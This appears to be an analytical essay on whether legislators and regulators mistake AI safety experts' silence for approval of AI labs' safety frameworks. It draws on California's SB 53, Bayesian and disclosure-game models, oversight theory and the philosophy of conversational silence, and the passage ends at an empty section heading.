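# Do Policymakers Read Silence from AI Safety Experts as Approval of AI Labs?

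## What it would mean for officials to read silence as approval

Legislators, regulators and their staff have to judge the safety claims of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and those companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Outside experts help officials judge these claims. When an expert objects publicly, officials know roughly where that expert stands, but they have to guess what silence means and may take it as approval. Some people who work on AI safety think officials often make this mistake, and that it has weakened the case for stronger action.

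Suppose an AI company in California publishes a new version of its plan for keeping its models from causing a catastrophe. A state legislator asks an aide whether the plan is any good. The aide reads it, gets lost in the part about test thresholds, searches the news and finds no well-known safety researcher criticising it. The aide's memo is due on Friday. Should the aide write that experts are satisfied, that nobody has complained, or nothing about experts at all?

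### The experts, the companies and the documents

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, advocates, funders and company staff whose stated aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It is small, with about 1,100 full-time equivalents according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 are in technical research. The community has no single spokesman. Some members work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while others think nobody who cares about safety should work at one.

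The document on the aide's desk is a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Much of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science for governments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or nuclear weapons, the lab tightens its security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. In the versions they surveyed, Meta committed to not releasing a model at its "high" risk level and to stopping development at "critical". OpenAI committed to halting development at its critical level until its safeguards met a set standard. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and the documents differ a good deal in where they set such thresholds and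 how often they require tests.

Labs first wrote these policies voluntarily. California then made them compulsory for the largest developers, with annual revenues above $500 million, through SB 53, a September 2025 law. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The lab must follow its own framework, review it every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the lab decides how strict to be on each.

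*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain behind this, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Such laws make the aide's problem routine, because a company can publish a framework that isn't good, and somebody has to judge whether it is.

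### Four situations that look the same from an official's desk

Silence here means that an official sees no public objection from people who the official expects would object if they disapproved. The definition depends on what the official sees because an official who searches for objections can find none in at least four different situations.

Experts may say nothing about a company's framework because they haven't read it and have no view on it. A dozen companies have frameworks, the frameworks keep changing, and most of the 1,100 people in the field have other work to do.

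An expert may also have a view and keep it private. The writer Ishual encountered this while circulating a statement in favour of banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, Ishual lists the reasons people gave for not signing a statement they agreed with, from quibbles over wording to a dislike of putting themselves forward. Private views can also be favourable, so an expert's silence does not reveal which kind of view they hold.

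A third possibility is that the expert objected, but only to the lab, in which case an aide who inferred approval would conclude the opposite of what the expert thought. An employee may have raised the problem in a meeting, or an outside evaluator may have raised it in comments on a draft. SB 53 does little to make such objections public. When a large lab releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it need not publish what those evaluators thought of its framework. The law also exempts certain employee reports to the authorities from California's public records act, although the Attorney General may pass them on to the Legislature.

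Finally, experts may have objected in public without the official hearing of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve companies' frameworks against a detailed list of criteria, on the premise that such a new kind of document will inevitably have shortcomings. It is a technical paper with the criteria in an appendix, and an aide who searches only the news could easily miss it. Bengio and colleagues also report that analysts have questioned how clear the frameworks are and how robust their thresholds are, and that few frameworks contain the explicit numerical risk limits that are normal in aviation or nuclear power.

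An official could find the published criticism by spending an afternoon reading the relevant literature, and could learn who had read the framework by making a few phone calls. Private views and confidential objections are harder to find because the people who hold them have decided not to share them widely.

### Endorsement and non-opposition

Endorsing something means judging it good or adequate, whereas non-opposition means taking no stand against it, whatever one thinks of it. The *International AI Safety Report* makes clear in its opening pages that its advisory panel, which has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy. A reader who took the panel's participation as support for safety frameworks would be mistaking non-opposition for endorsement, despite an explicit warning that most silences lack.

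An endorsement also has to be of something in particular. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators call publishing frameworks an industry best practice, and in the same sentence they find that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. These findings are compatible, just as an expert can support a law that requires frameworks and think poorly of every framework written so far.

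### The four steps from silence to a decision

For silence to work as endorsement, four things have to happen:

1. The official notices that the experts have not objected.
2. The official believes that these experts would have objected if they disapproved.
3. The official takes the lack of objection for agreement.
4. The official acts on that belief.

The claim that officials read silence as approval depends on several conditions and fails if any one of them does. One condition is that officials notice the silence, which is less automatic than it sounds. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, the sort of document that an aide writes or reads, refers to catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of". An analyst can cite a warning, but is unlikely to notice an absence of warnings unless somebody thinks to look for it.

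Even if the aide does look, the aide can learn something from finding no objections only if they expected experts to protest. An aide who assumes that safety researchers are too busy to read frameworks, or that lab employees cannot speak freely, has no reason to change their view when they find none.

Even an aide who expected a protest might conclude only that nobody will object. A legislator who goes ahead on that advice is relying on a lack of opposition, and may be right that there is none. This case is hard to study because the vote looks the same as one cast in the belief that the experts approved. A legislator who would have voted that way whatever the experts thought has not acted on their silence, even if the memo mentions it.

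A chain of four steps can be unlikely even when each step is moderately likely. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before it (an invented figure), all four would happen in about one case in four, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

### Frameworks, releases and positions on bills

Officials might read silence as approval when labs publish frameworks, release models or take positions on legislation. There are reasons to read the silence differently in each case.

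Experts have no deadline for objecting to a lab's framework, so an aide who finds no criticism cannot tell whether they have finished reading it. Experts may also have too little information to judge it. According to Bengio and colleagues, there are still few outside assessments of whether labs comply with their frameworks, partly because labs make so little information public and no standard external audit exists. A careful researcher could reasonably wait to judge a promise until there is some evidence on whether the lab keeps it.

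A model release has a date, but critics may not be ready to comment by then. SB 53 allows a lab to publish its safety report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may first see the evidence when customers already have the product. The lab may also redact material to protect trade secrets or security. Silence in the first week probably means that people are still reading the report.

Bills have scheduled hearings and votes, so experts know when an objection would count, which makes their silence look more meaningful. But it can be unclear what the silence is about. In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A safety researcher who did not respond might have welcomed the change, or might have wanted a far stronger one but seen no point in attacking a step in the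 right direction. An aide could read the same silence as approval of the amendment or as approval of OpenAI.

### Who thinks silence misleads officials

The complaint comes mostly from people who want AI development to stop. Leahy and Gabe made it when safety frameworks were new, after talking to politicians, investors and members of the AI safety community. They wrote that many in the community privately believed progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) should stop, but were much more vocal in public in support of "responsible scaling policies", the name Anthropic still gives its framework. As a result, Leahy and Gabe kept hearing that they were a minority and that most of the community saw an acceptable way to carry on. They accused the researcher Paul Christiano, whose ideas they associated with these policies, of the "loudest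 silence".

This is first-hand testimony from campaigners with a stake in the answer. The researchers they describe had also spoken in favor of the policies, so a politician who thought those researchers could accept further development was relying partly on what they had said, not only on their silence.

Ishual's argument depends on silence alone. Ishual writes that every bit of silence reinforces society's belief that few experts want a ban, and policymakers are among the people Ishual most wants to reach. But an official could infer from the silence that few experts want a ban, dismiss the whole worry as a fringe opinion, and still not know whether experts approve of a particular lab's framework.

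A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference. This answers the charge of lying but not the question of what a politician who hears only the $15 campaign will conclude. In a 2025 debate over whether lab researchers should speak out, one such researcher raised a more direct doubt, expecting a few more voices to change little when eminent scientists had already given the warning.

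### Rival explanations

Officials may treat silence in several ways other than as approval. This may vary by official, and the same official may treat silence about a framework differently from silence about a bill. Still, these possibilities lead to different predictions.

If officials read silence as approval, we would expect some of them to cite the lack of expert objections when they defend a framework, a release or a bill. We would also expect them to be unsettled when an expert they had assumed was content objects.

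Officials may never notice the silence, since they deal with what reaches them. If so, most could not tell you which safety experts had commented on a given framework. A new objection might still have an effect by drawing attention to the subject, but officials would have no earlier belief about the experts for it to correct.

Officials might also notice the silence and conclude that the experts do not care enough to object, or do not want to upset employers and funders. People in this field often change employers. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since gone to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves are not improper, but they give officials an explanation for silence other than approval.

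The remaining possibility is that officials ignore safety researchers' statements and watch their conduct. Officials would then read a researcher's decision to stay at a lab as approval of the lab, whatever the researcher says in interviews. Several people in the field have treated leaving as a signal. Benton (2026) explains a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, appealed to lab researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

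Resignations are a poor test of whether officials read silence as approval, because people who resign on principle usually explain why. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. But Coxon announced the departure in a viral post about human extinction, and the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown within days. To separate the effect of leaving from the effect of speaking out, it would help to know how officials respond to a researcher who leaves without commenting publicly, or to one who issues the same warning and stays.

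## When the absence of objections is evidence

Officials who read silence as approval would sometimes be right. If no newspaper has reported a fire at the state capitol, there almost certainly wasn't one. The same reasoning can work for a lab's safety framework, provided that experts would have objected to a bad one and that officials would have heard the objections. The more likely each of those conditions is, the more an official can conclude from silence.

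### What one silence is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Let p be the probability, before the official looks for objections, that a framework is adequate. The objection rate, the probability that experts object publicly, has two values: a if the framework is adequate and b if it is inadequate. Experts then stay silent with probability 1 − a or 1 − b. After finding no objections, the official should believe the framework adequate with probability

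p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

Suppose the official starts out 50% confident that a framework is adequate, and experts object to 80% of inadequate frameworks and 10% of adequate ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 100 such frameworks, experts would raise no objection to 45 of the 50 adequate ones and 10 of the 50 inadequate ones. Since 45 of the 55 uncontested frameworks are adequate, silence justifies raising the official's estimate to about 82%.

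Now suppose that confidentiality agreements, worries about jobs and lack of time mean that experts object to only 30% of inadequate frameworks. They now stay silent on 35 of the 50 inadequate frameworks and the same 45 adequate ones. The justified estimate that a framework is adequate, given silence, falls to 56%, so the official learns very little from the lack of objections.

Silence is about equally weak evidence if experts speak freely but only a quarter of their objections reach the official. Experts object to 40 of the 50 inadequate frameworks, but the official hears only 10 of those objections, so 40 of the 50 look uncontested. The justified estimate that an uncontested framework is adequate is then 55%. The official can fix this problem by searching harder for objections, which wouldn't help if experts had never made them.

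An official will read too much into silence by assuming that experts object to 80% of inadequate frameworks when they object to only 30%. If no expert objects to a framework, this official will be 82% confident that it is adequate, while the evidence supports 56%. The official's logic is sound, but the assumption is wrong. Of every 80 frameworks that pass without objection, the official expects about 15 to be inadequate, but 35 are.

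Experience may not correct the mistake. Over 100 frameworks, this official expects 55 silences and gets 80, because experts object less often than the official thought. But the official could instead conclude that labs write better frameworks than expected. That explanation fits the numbers equally well, since experts who object to 80% of inadequate frameworks and 10% of adequate ones would also be silent 80 times if 86% of frameworks were adequate. After each new silence, the official would then be 96% confident that the framework was adequate, when the evidence supported only 56%.

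The two rates also determine how strong an objection is as evidence. Besides the examples above, the table includes a campaigner who objects to nearly every framework and a lab employee who almost never objects in public.

| Who might object | Objection rate if inadequate | Objection rate if adequate | Chance it is adequate after silence | Chance it is adequate after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
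| Experts who speak freely | 80% | 10% | 82% | 11% |
| Experts under constraints | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |
| Free experts, a quarter of objections heard | 20% | 2.5% | 55% | 11% |
| Campaigner | 95% | 90% | 67% | 49% |
| Lab employee | 2% | 0.1% | just over 50% | 5% |

Officials learn almost nothing from a lab employee's silence about a safety framework, but a great deal from an employee's objection. A campaigner's objections barely change their estimate of how good the framework is, though a campaigner's silence would be unexpected evidence in its favour. Officials learn most from the silence of someone who criticises bad frameworks and leaves good ones alone, and they can only know that a person does this by having watched them do it.

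If experts objected equally often to good and bad frameworks, silence would carry no information about their quality. Silence could even count against a framework, since a vague document may draw fewer objections than a precise one that gives critics specific thresholds to attack.

All of this concerns whether the framework is adequate. Silence is weaker evidence that experts approve of it, because many experts have no view. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, ten have read a framework and approve of it, ten have read it and disapprove, and eighty haven't read it. Three of the critics object publicly, as does one approver who dislikes a detail. Of the 96 experts who stay silent, nine approve.

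### Several silent experts

An aide might reasonably be more confident that the framework is adequate after finding five experts silent than after finding one. If the constrained rates of 30% and 10% apply to each expert separately, one expert's silence is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times as likely when the framework is adequate as when it isn't. If the five decide independently, the ratio for all five being silent is 0.9/0.7 to the fifth power, or about 3.5, which raises an even prior to 78%.

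The multiplication is valid only if the experts' reasons for silence are independent. If one shared cause determines whether any of them speaks, such as a funder all five would rather not embarrass, five silences provide no more evidence than one, and the answer stays at 56%.

Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose there is an even chance that something is keeping all the experts quiet whatever they think, and that otherwise they decide independently at the same rates. Five silences then justify 58% confidence. That figure peaks at about six experts and falls back to 50% by fifty. Fifty people with even a modest tendency to quibble would almost never all stay quiet by chance, so if an official hears no objections from any of them, something is probably keeping them quiet.

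### Sellers who keep quiet

Bayes' rule takes the objection rates as given. Economists have tried to derive them by asking when an informed person would choose to reveal what they know.

The classic models, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in separate papers in 1981, involve a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Milgrom's 2009 review, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, calls these models persuasion games. In them, sellers try to influence what buyers do by giving them verifiable information.

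Silence can be bad news when labs choose whether to disclose their results. Suppose an outside evaluator privately grades labs' frameworks from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and lets each lab decide whether to publish its grade. If officials assumed that a silent lab had an average grade of 3, labs with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Officials would then know that the silent labs had at most a 3, and would put them at 2 on average. Labs with a 3 would now gain by publishing, and once they did, so would labs with a 2. Officials would end up inferring that any lab still silent had a 1.

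Officials should suspect a lab's silence about its own framework because the lab wants them to think well of it. Silence from an expert who wants stricter rules is instead a reason to think better of the framework. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of a civil engineers' association that always wants more spending on infrastructure. The association will give the country's bridges a failing grade whatever their condition, so voters should ignore its bad news unless they can check it, but its silence might be good news.

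In the pure form of the model, if a safety expert who wants stricter rules stays silent, the official can conclude that the framework has no flaws. This is a far stronger conclusion than any in the table, and it depends on strong assumptions. The expert must be able to prove any flaw and lose nothing by objecting, and the official must know that the expert has read the framework. The official must also reason through every round, and people in laboratory versions of the game often infer less from silence than the theory requires.

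The argument fails when the person keeping quiet may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. If shareholders can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and look the same as a manager with none.

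The same can happen with experts. Suppose the worst flaw in a framework is equally likely to have any score from 0 (harmless) to 100 (disastrous), and an expert who wants the official to worry has a 75% chance of having read the document. In equilibrium, the expert publicises any flaw above 33 and keeps quiet about smaller ones. Half of all silences then come from experts who haven't read the document, where the flaw averages 50, and half from experts who found a flaw below 33, where it averages about 17. The official can't tell the two kinds of silence apart and so estimates the flaw at 33. An expert who has found a flaw of 20 stays quiet because revealing it would reassure the official by lowering that estimate to 20.

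So silence lowers this official's estimate from 50 to 33, compared with zero in the pure disclosure game. If the chance that the expert has read the framework is only 25%, silence lowers the estimate only slightly, to 46. The 25% figure is probably more realistic, since most people in the AI safety community have not studied most frameworks.

Officials can interpret experts' silence much better if they find out which experts have read the framework. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modeled investors who might learn whether a firm had received information, and found that firms withheld less when investors were more likely to learn this. An aide could call five experts and ask only whether they have read the framework.

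### Objections that cost something

Objecting usually has some downside for an expert, even if it's only a few days' work. That can make silence less informative, as in the example with constraints, but a moderate downside can also make silence easier to interpret. In a 1992 model by Jan Potters and Frans van Winden, an interest group knows something that a policymaker does not and can pay to lobby. The policymaker learns from the group's choice, even when the group chooses not to lobby.

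Suppose an expert knows whether a framework's flaws are serious or minor. The official wants to act only on serious flaws and will leave the framework alone if the expert says nothing. Getting the official to act is worth 10 to the expert if the flaws are serious and 3 if they are minor.

If objecting carries a penalty of 5, the expert objects to serious flaws but not to minor ones. The official can then safely infer from silence that the framework has no serious flaws, but not that it is good.

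If objecting lowers the expert's payoff by 2, an official who acted on every objection would tempt the expert to object even to minor flaws, and would end up acting on those too. The official therefore acts on only some objections, two-thirds of them in this example. An expert who has found only minor flaws then gains nothing on average by objecting and loses nothing, and so sometimes objects. An expert who has found a serious flaw still always objects. Objections are now less reliable evidence of serious flaws, but silence still means that the flaws are minor.

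Suppose persuading an official to act on a serious flaw is worth 10 points to an expert. If the burden of objecting is 12 points, nobody objects to anything, and silence is uninformative. The same happens with a burden of 5 if experts see only a 40% chance of persuading the official, because objecting to a serious flaw is then worth only 4. Some lab researchers say that a few more voices would change little. If they believe it, their silence reflects their opinion of politicians and is not evidence of what they think of the lab.

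On this model, a safety expert's silence means the expert thinks a problem isn't serious enough to justify what they would lose by objecting. That would be useful to an official who knew the size of that loss. An official who guesses that it is 5 when it is 12 will conclude that there are no serious flaws, which is the same mistake as assuming an objection rate of 80% when the true rate is 30%.

### Waiting for the alarm

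Busy legislators may do none of this reasoning. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give affected people ways to complain and step in when somebody does. Waiting for alarms takes Congress much less effort, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that it need not mean giving up on oversight. It may even improve agencies' behaviour, since an agency that expects complaints has a reason to avoid causing them.

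A legislator can treat AI labs this way without having an opinion about what experts think. Because no one complains, the legislator works on something else and neither notices the experts' silence nor mistakes it for agreement. Most officials may treat most frameworks this way.

The arrangement works best when the people harmed by a violation know about it. A farmer whose subsidy doesn't arrive will call a member of Congress. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes that haven't happened, so no injured party can complain, and legislators depend on experts to raise the alarm.

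Cameron and Gordon call the people who might raise an alarm sentinels, and describe several ways they can mislead. Students complain about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high, so a professor who relies on complaints will hear about only one kind of mistake. A lab's customers probably behave similarly, since they complain when safeguards block a harmless request but have little reason to write in when safeguards are too weak. Sentinels can also raise the alarm too often. A judge who dissents too readily to attract the Supreme Court's attention may teach the Court to ignore the dissents, and a safety advocate who condemns every release may teach a committee to ignore the warnings.

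In Cameron and Gordon's model, a sentinel does not always get evidence that a politician has chosen wrongly, and the chance of getting it can depend on what the politician chose. Similarly, a lab that tests for a danger and publishes a poor result gives its critics much more to use than a lab that skips the test. If officials treat the critics' silence about the second lab as a good sign, they reward it for not testing.

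In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) derived conditions under which legislators can adapt to bureaucrats' greater expertise and delegation improves government, and others under which delegation amounts to abdication. If a legislature leaves frameworks to the labs and waits for experts to complain, it moves closer to abdication when those experts have less access to information or less freedom to speak.

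### "I would have heard about it by now"

Philosophers have also asked when hearing nothing justifies a conclusion. Sanford Goldberg of Northwestern University named one common form of this reasoning in the title of a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, on the grounds that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the friend's news sources hadn't covered it much.

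Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, argue that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence when five conditions, which they take from Goldberg, all hold. There must be a source that covers the subject. The source must be reliable enough to find the facts and pass them on. It must have had enough time to do so. No report has arrived. Finally, the person waiting must be receptive, meaning that a report would have reached them and they would have noticed it.

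Hearing no report that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed easily passes this test, since everyone would know within the hour if it had. An aide has much weaker grounds for treating silence about a lab's new framework as evidence that experts don't object. A source exists, but its coverage is patchy and slow, and the aide may never see what it publishes. The aide can be sure only that no report has arrived, which is the easiest of the five conditions to satisfy and the least informative by itself.

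Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends Goldberg's reasoning to people who rely on experts. Levy argues that the public can often trust scientists who don't answer an objection, because a good objection would have been dealt with by now. The public needs good grounds to believe that experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved an answer, that they would have changed their minds if it were strong enough, and that news of the change would have got out.

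The third belief is the weakest. Levy imagines a video arguing that climate scientists have the range for a key estimate of warming slightly wrong. He concludes that viewers couldn't dismiss it because they hadn't heard the claim before, since nobody would report so small a correction. The principle applies only to the broad outlines of subjects that matter to public policy. By that standard, an official could fairly assume that a scientific consensus against the possibility of catastrophic AI risk would have made the news. The official couldn't assume the same of an objection that a particular lab has set its threshold for biological weapons too high, which is the sort of detail Levy excludes.

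Levy's argument also shows how silence can hurt a critic. When one researcher criticizes a framework and the rest of the field says nothing, an official may conclude that the criticism was weak, since colleagues would otherwise have joined in. That inference is fair if the colleagues have read the criticism and would usually have backed it if it were sound. If they were busy or bound by confidentiality, the official has dismissed a good objection because of a silence that had nothing to do with its merits. Levy accepts that the two situations can feel exactly the same to the official.

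### Silence in a conversation

Goldberg's second argument about silence is that if somebody makes an assertion in a conversation and a listener says nothing, the others may presume that the listener accepts it. Goldberg (2022), in *When Silence "Speaks"*, bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity in which people contribute what the exchange requires. Someone who silently disagrees is being uncooperative, because the others will carry on under a false impression.

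In *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, Klieber (2024) distinguishes three versions of Goldberg's principle. In the weakest, others may presume only that a silent listener has not rejected the claim, and in a stronger version they may presume that the listener accepts it. In the strongest, which applies when people are seriously trying to exchange reliable information, they may presume that the listener believes it. An official who moves from the weakest version to the strongest is close to treating a lack of opposition as endorsement.

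Goldberg says the presumption doesn't hold if the exchange isn't a cooperative conversation, or if the listener's silence is best explained by a stronger reason to keep quiet. Klieber's examples include being one of a large crowd, thinking the matter is trivial, and facing serious consequences for speaking up.

Suppose a lab's representative tells a committee that the company's framework is as strict as any in the industry, the chair invites comments, and a safety researcher at the same table moves on to another topic. On Goldberg's view, the committee members may presume that the researcher accepts the claim. But publishing a framework on a company's website doesn't start a conversation between safety experts and officials, and the experts may not know that a particular official exists. So Goldberg's defence of reading silence as acceptance gives officials little justification for reading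 a whole field's silence that way.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects the presumption itself. People keep quiet to save their objections for when they matter, because they lack power, or because they are shy or come from a culture that discourages open disagreement. Silence also has many uses besides assent, and people are often just tired and thinking about something else. Lackey argues that these reasons are too common to count as exceptions, since they are part of nearly every conversation. The other participants also usually can't tell why someone is silent.

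Lackey also disputes Goldberg's evidence that people treat silence as acceptance. Goldberg cites well-known sayings, including Martin Luther King's remark that there comes a time when silence is betrayal. Lackey points out that King was urging people to speak against the Vietnam War, which he would hardly have needed to do if everyone already spoke up whenever they disagreed. For the same reason, when campaigners tell AI safety researchers that their silence reads as consent, this is not strong evidence that it does.

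Goldberg replies to this in the chapter *Silence Misinterpreted*. He grants that silence under oppression usually reflects many things other than acceptance, but argues that the presumption helps explain why silencing people wrongs them. If nobody took silence for acceptance, silencing people would not also misrepresent what they think. He also compares the presumption to our readiness to believe what people tell us, which we keep even though people sometimes lie. Tanesini agrees with Lackey about the importance of power in *Speech in non-ideal conditions* (2023). Klieber would drop the general rule and interpret silences case by case.

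Lackey's view is the better one for an official. A default is useful when a person has to interpret a stranger's silence on the spot, but an official with a week to decide can ask who has read the framework and who is free to discuss it. Anyone who relies on a default is in effect assuming a high objection rate, and the earlier arithmetic showed what happens when that assumption is wrong.

### Who ought to object

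The two philosophers also disagree about who has a duty to speak. Goldberg thinks anyone in a conversation who rejects a claim is under some pressure to say so, because silence might mislead the others. Lackey (2018) argues in *The Duty to Object* that the duty varies, and is stronger for people with expertise, authority and secure positions, who are more likely to be believed and have less to lose. It also depends on what others do, so someone who would otherwise have to object may be free to keep quiet once another person has objected well.

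If experts behaved as Lackey thinks they should, officials could treat some silences as stronger evidence of approval than others. A tenured professor's silence would be stronger evidence than a junior lab employee's. Silence from everybody would be stronger evidence than silence from everybody but one, since a single good objection excuses the rest from objecting. An official would therefore be wrong to conclude from the others' silence that they disagreed with the one critic.

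Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity. Nobody can object to everything, and those who try get a reputation for complaining and others stop listening to them, so people may choose when to object. That makes it hard to infer much from any one silence. A safety researcher who says nothing about a framework may be saving their objections for a vote next month.

Choosing when to object carries a risk, because speaking about one case can make silence about another more misleading. Lackey gives the example of two murder suspects, both innocent. If a witness tells the police only that the first is innocent, the second looks guilty. Similarly, if a researcher criticises one lab's framework in detail and says nothing about a rival's, an official may think the rival's is sound, even if the researcher never read it.

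Sometimes, though, an expert has a duty to object immediately. In Lackey's example, a cancer researcher at a conference hears a colleague praise a treatment that the researcher has found, over three years of study, to be ineffective and often harmful. An outside evaluator who has seen a lab's unpublished test results may be in much the same position, as the only person outside the company who knows that a safeguard failed. But the evaluator may have signed an agreement not to discuss the results, and an official who knew about the duty but not the agreement would find the evaluator's silence reassuring.

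## How silent AI safety experts are, and why

AI safety experts often criticise labs in public, so an official who has heard no objections probably hasn't looked hard for them. The silence that could mislead officials comes mainly from experts, often the best informed, who work at the labs, test models for them under contract, or share funders and friends with people who do.

### What the community has said

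In May 2023, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, so it was not really an objection to their companies. A legislator could learn from it that many experts were worried about AI, but not whether they thought any particular lab was handling the danger well.

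Signatories of an October 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. They were objecting to what several labs are trying to build, though the statement doesn't single out any lab.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised that statement, works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and also assesses individual companies. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. These are the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

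| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. They said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

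An aide who found these grades could not honestly write that experts were satisfied, but might wonder whether anything would satisfy this panel. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Low grades from frequent critics are weak evidence, but the differences between grades, such as a B− for one framework and an F for another, are more useful.

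The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. An official can learn that the panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, but not what Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, thinks of it. Unless Russell says more about the framework, the official can only guess his opinion.

Other critics have named companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates labs' safety frameworks, and Zach Stein-Perlman ran two websites assessing labs' conduct and safety claims, which he last updated in September 2025. That year, an open letter titled *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from freeing its business from nonprofit control. The nonprofit's chairman announced in May that it would keep control after all.

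Some insiders' complaints reach the public through other people. In one essay, an outside critic accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then advancing it. Some employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment. The critic attributes several claims to unnamed people familiar with the leadership's thinking. An official who read the essay would see one campaigner's argument and could not tell how many insiders agreed with it.

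### Who has mostly not spoken

The Future of Life Institute chose its reviewers partly for having no conflicts of interest. This sensible criterion tends to exclude lab staff and paid evaluators, who have seen evidence the reviewers have not. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it.

In a 2025 essay, Ishual and Mateusz Bagiński urged lab employees to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence over the current race to build it. Several did so in comments under the essay. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined. Nanda would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked for everyone to be shut down. This is an insider's guess, but nobody in the discussion proposed a much higher number.

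Labs control much of what outside evaluators can publish. OpenAI told the institute that a nondisclosure agreement covers results from testing before a model's release, or that evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, as Google DeepMind does over its equivalent documents.

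These terms don't always prevent criticism. METR, the evaluation organisation, published its own account of one round of testing after OpenAI had reviewed it, and said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But METR did not directly evaluate a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI says METR had limited capacity and was already working with the company on a longer assessment. So an aide who noticed that METR had published no criticism of GPT-5.5 could mostly attribute that to METR's workload.

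Labs' agreements with evaluators can make everyone who tested a given model less likely to object publicly, which matters because so few people get to test it. An official can check for such restrictions fairly easily by asking the lab for its publication terms, but it is harder to find out what the evaluators would have written without those terms.

Some evaluators work for governments. OpenAI says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. A legislator could therefore find silence reassuring when another part of the same government had found problems and not published them.

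### Agreements not to criticise

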